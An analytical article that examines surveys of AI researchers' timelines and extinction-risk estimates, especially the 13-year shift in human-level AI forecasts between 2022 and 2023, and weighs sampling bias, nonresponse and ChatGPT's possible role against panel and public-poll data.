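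Other surveys also suggest that the level is uncertain. In the other team's 2019 survey, which included a similar question, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In 2022, AI experts surveyed by Karger and his co-authors gave a median probability of 3% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. All these figures are small, but the difference between 2% and 10% is large for anyone deciding what to do.

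Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also pointed out that she had written up the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

Biased wording matters less when comparing survey waves, just as framing matters less for the shift in dates than for the dates themselves. It could make the 5% estimate wrong without hiding a large rise between waves.

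### What researchers worry about without a prompt

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to try to avoid suggesting an answer. The respondents worked in universities, industry and government. The team tried sorting the replies with automated methods, then went back to coding them by hand to capture the full range of worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the survey and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

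This result and ESPAI's can both be true of the same people. If 100 researchers each thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the world with false information, all 100 might name false information as their top worry. The first survey would then show nobody naming extinction as their top worry, while ESPAI would show a median extinction risk of 5%.

People who are asked an open question about what worries them most name something already on their minds, and because they have to choose, a worry that everyone ranks second could go unmentioned. Asking for a probability instead makes them consider a risk they may not have thought about for months, and some will write 5% because 0% seems too confident.

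ESPAI suggests that extinction is not AI researchers' top concern. In 2023, respondents rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% said the same of AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. The scenario closest to the extinction questions, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right, ranked seventh.

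Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can rank high because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. The UCL question has the same ambiguity. A researcher who names false information may think extinction is impossible, or just much less likely. The UCL team says its replies are useful for showing how researchers see risk now, not for predicting anything, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether the 5% is too high.

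## Whether researchers changed their minds, and whether ChatGPT was the cause

ESPAI measures the average belief of whoever answers, and that average can move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five of ten respondents expect HLMI in 2040 and the other five expect it in 2080, so the mean is 2060. A year later, the team surveys ten different people, and eight say 2040 and two say 2080. Even if nobody has changed their mind, the mean has dropped to 2048, nearly as large a drop as in the real surveys.

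Given the result of Yuen's test, chance alone is a poor explanation for the shift in HLMI dates. Researchers may have changed their minds, but the shift could also have occurred because the field contained different people in 2023 or because different people chose to answer the survey.

### Different people in the field

The growth from two venues to six explains very little, since authors from the old and new venues gave nearly the same HLMI date.

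Even at the same two venues, the authors change from year to year. The 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 survey to people who had published in 2022. If newcomers expect HLMI sooner than veterans do, turnover could make the forecast date earlier. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. But they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

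In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up about 39% of those in the regional comparison. Even if the 2022 sample had included no such people, though it certainly included some, adding them would have made the aggregate forecast only about four years earlier (39% of 11), well short of the 13-year shift. This estimate is crude because the aggregate forecast isn't a simple average of each group's date.

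### Who chose to answer

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 17% took its survey in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If those who didn't respond hold different views from those who did, participation bias affects the results.

This bias can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Small differences in wording, answer format and date may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

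AI Impacts tries to prevent this kind of self-selection. It writes to each author individually and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders. The team had first tested the survey on two small groups, and decided to pay everyone because the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Payment also gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

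Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who did not. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among responders as among non-responders, and the share of women was 66% as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author.

Most of these traits had no significant association with people's answers about HLMI. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about one in ten of either group. So correcting for these imbalances would probably change little. The comparison can't detect a difference in opinion, though, since it can't distinguish researchers who ignored the email because they think human-level AI is a silly subject from those who were busy.

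As with framing, bias in who answers the survey could produce a shift only if that bias changed. By October 2023 the survey was well known and AI was in the news, so people who expected HLMI soon may have become more eager to answer. AI Impacts says that people who work on AI safety often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it.

This is less worrying for the risk results, because even respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median extinction probability of 5%. Grace and colleagues don't report a similar check for dates. But the 2023 invitations linked to earlier results, which put HLMI around 2060, so any influence on respondents was probably toward later dates.

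Respondents who don't finish a survey can also distort its results. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished, compared with 95% in 2023. This difference hardly affects the predicted dates, because about 90% of respondents in each wave gave a usable answer on either HLMI or FAOL.

Nonresponse could matter a great deal for the main risk question, which about 76% of respondents answered in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. Among those who answered, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have given a figure below 10%, the 2022 share would have been about 36%, and there would have been no fall. That is the most extreme case, and people may well have stopped out of boredom rather than lack of concern, but the evidence for a fall in concern is still weaker than the evidence for the shift in dates.

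A change in who answered would have to be large and sudden to move the HLMI date by 13 years, and none of the checks found one. Many researchers probably did change their minds, but the survey can't show how many or by how much.

### The same people, asked twice

Surveying the same researchers repeatedly would show whether they had changed their minds, and AI Impacts planned to do this. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a follow-up from 2019. It gave previous participants the same questions they had received the first time, so that it could compare "exactly the same samples of researchers over time."

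Neither its page on the 2022 survey nor the 2025 journal paper includes results from this panel. Those results could not have shown whether ChatGPT changed researchers' minds, because the 2022 survey came before its release, but they would have been a good baseline if someone had surveyed the same people again in 2023.

The 2019 follow-up did publish a small panel, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. In 2016, the combined forecast of these 49 people gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. In 2019, the date moved to 2076, so the wait they expected had grown from 46 years to 57.

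With only 49 people, this change wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of conference authors in 2019, whose average date for human-level AI was 2060. Their reanalysis of the full 2016 sample gave 2058. The two samples' averages were almost identical, while the people who answered twice seem to have moved their date by 14 years. That shift may be noise, but it shows why a stable average is weak evidence that individuals have kept the same views.

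### What else happened in those fourteen months

If many researchers did bring their dates forward, the timing suggests that something between August 2022 and October 2023 caused this. The HLMI date moved by 13 years in that period, after moving by one year in the previous six.

The 2019 result strengthens this argument, because surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022 all gave a date close to 2060. The 2023 drop therefore doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend or a correction of an unusually late date in 2022. Zhang and colleagues' 2060 isn't strictly comparable with ESPAI's dates, because they combined the answers differently and used an easier definition, under which machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

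ChatGPT's effect is hard to separate from the effects of GPT-4, the rival chatbots, the open letters and the first steps towards regulation, which all came in the same period. ESPAI has no wave between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its results would look the same if ChatGPT had changed no one's mind and GPT-4 had changed everyone's.

The survey had no comparison group of researchers who had never heard of ChatGPT, and by October 2023 such researchers would have been hard to find. Without one, it is hard to separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences. Comparing heavy users with people who had barely tried it would have been a weaker substitute. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by region, seniority, venue and amount of prior thought, but not by chatbot use.

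The pattern of answers is what one would expect if researchers were learning from what language models could do. Forecasts for language tasks moved most clearly, while those for truck drivers and for proving theorems hardly changed. General excitement about AI should have brought most forecasts forward. The open letters are also an unlikely reason for the earlier dates, because they were about danger and estimates of extinction risk didn't rise. The pattern can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, since both are language models.

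Researchers had also changed their forecasts about language well before ChatGPT. According to Zhang and colleagues, the date for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one. They suggest that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, may have been the reason. This 25-year shift is much larger than the six years ESPAI measured for the same task between 2022 and 2023, though the two surveys calculated their dates differently. The date for human-level AI didn't change in 2019, so a change in forecasts about writing doesn't necessarily change forecasts about everything else, and it isn't clear why it would have in 2023.

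Grace and colleagues also asked respondents in each wave whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If ChatGPT had convinced most researchers that progress had suddenly sped up, the share would probably have risen by more than four points between 2022 and 2023. But the question covered only each respondent's own area, so a robotics researcher could have been impressed by ChatGPT without seeing faster progress in robotics.

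The simplest solution would be to ask respondents why they chose their dates. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire opens with a request for "current best guesses", and Grace and colleagues report no reasons for the dates in either year. Their closest question was how much slower past AI progress would have been with less funding, less research effort or smaller falls in the cost of computing. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 thought the cost of computing mattered most, so their view of what drives progress seems to have changed less than their view of when HLMI will arrive.

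Another disadvantage of a new sample is that anyone who didn't answer in 2022 has no earlier forecast to explain, and would have to remember what they used to think.

Some researchers have publicly described how their views changed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, who want the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, writes that after a decade in AI she has been "surprised again and again" every few months, however often she updates her predictions. The signatories aren't typical of the field, but if other researchers had the same experience, ChatGPT was one of many surprises over several years.

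There is fairly good evidence that language models changed researchers' timelines in 2022 and 2023, but the main evidence that ChatGPT in particular did so is that it came first and was the most famous.

### How the public compares

Polls of the public usually ask about worry and seldom about dates, so they are easier to compare with ESPAI's questions about concern than with the HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues cite a July 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters, in which about 80% thought AI spreading misinformation was an important concern, close to the figure for AI researchers. 68% of the voters were concerned about mass unemployment, while 47% of the researchers were concerned about automation leaving most people economically powerless. The researchers were asked about a more extreme scenario, which may explain some of the difference.

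In the same poll, the third of voters who said they had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who hadn't. Researchers, who knew the technology far better than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. So using a chatbot doesn't obviously make people more worried, though people who are already relaxed about AI may be quicker to try one.

By the autumn of 2026, both the American public and AI researchers had doubts about the pace of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. In November, Sandle reported similar unease among AI researchers. These polls used different questions and each measured opinion only once, so they can show that people were uneasy, but not whether the unease began with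 ChatGPT.

### Forecasts since 2023

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike ESPAI's published waves. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It also surveys members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Despite the title, the repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, not about when human-level AI will arrive. Panelists rated the impact on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

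| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are real updates, because the same people answered both times. On average, experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts over those nine months, while the public's barely changed. Individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of all the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within a point. If the HLMI shift in 2023 was similar, a good number of researchers moved their dates later even though the average moved earlier.

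The panel began in 2025, so it has no data from the months around ChatGPT's release. It did collect forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

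The panel's 2050 date doesn't show that timelines have lengthened since ESPAI found 2047 for HLMI in 2023, because the two surveys have different respondents and different definitions, and the panel's definition excludes physical work. The panelists also forecast when most of their fellow panelists would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than the year it first exists.

This kind of question has caused confusion before. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a commenter complained that the institute had presented predictions of panelists' answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute corrected its wording. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI in 2030, which isn't the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance.

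The experts may also have underestimated short-term progress. In the spring 2026 survey, their median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus have also moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median year for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Some of that change may come from new forecasters joining the site. But it happened after ChatGPT was already familiar, which is hard to explain if its release was the only cause and forecasters adjusted to it all at once.

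The best test of that idea would be ESPAI's fourth wave, from 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys like ESPAI in a July forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon." Her October FAQ is still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog, and no results have followed it. If the HLMI date stayed near 2047 in the 2024 survey, that would fit a one-off reaction to the events of 2022 and 2023. If it dropped by several more years, researchers were probably responding to continuing progress, of which ChatGPT was only the start.
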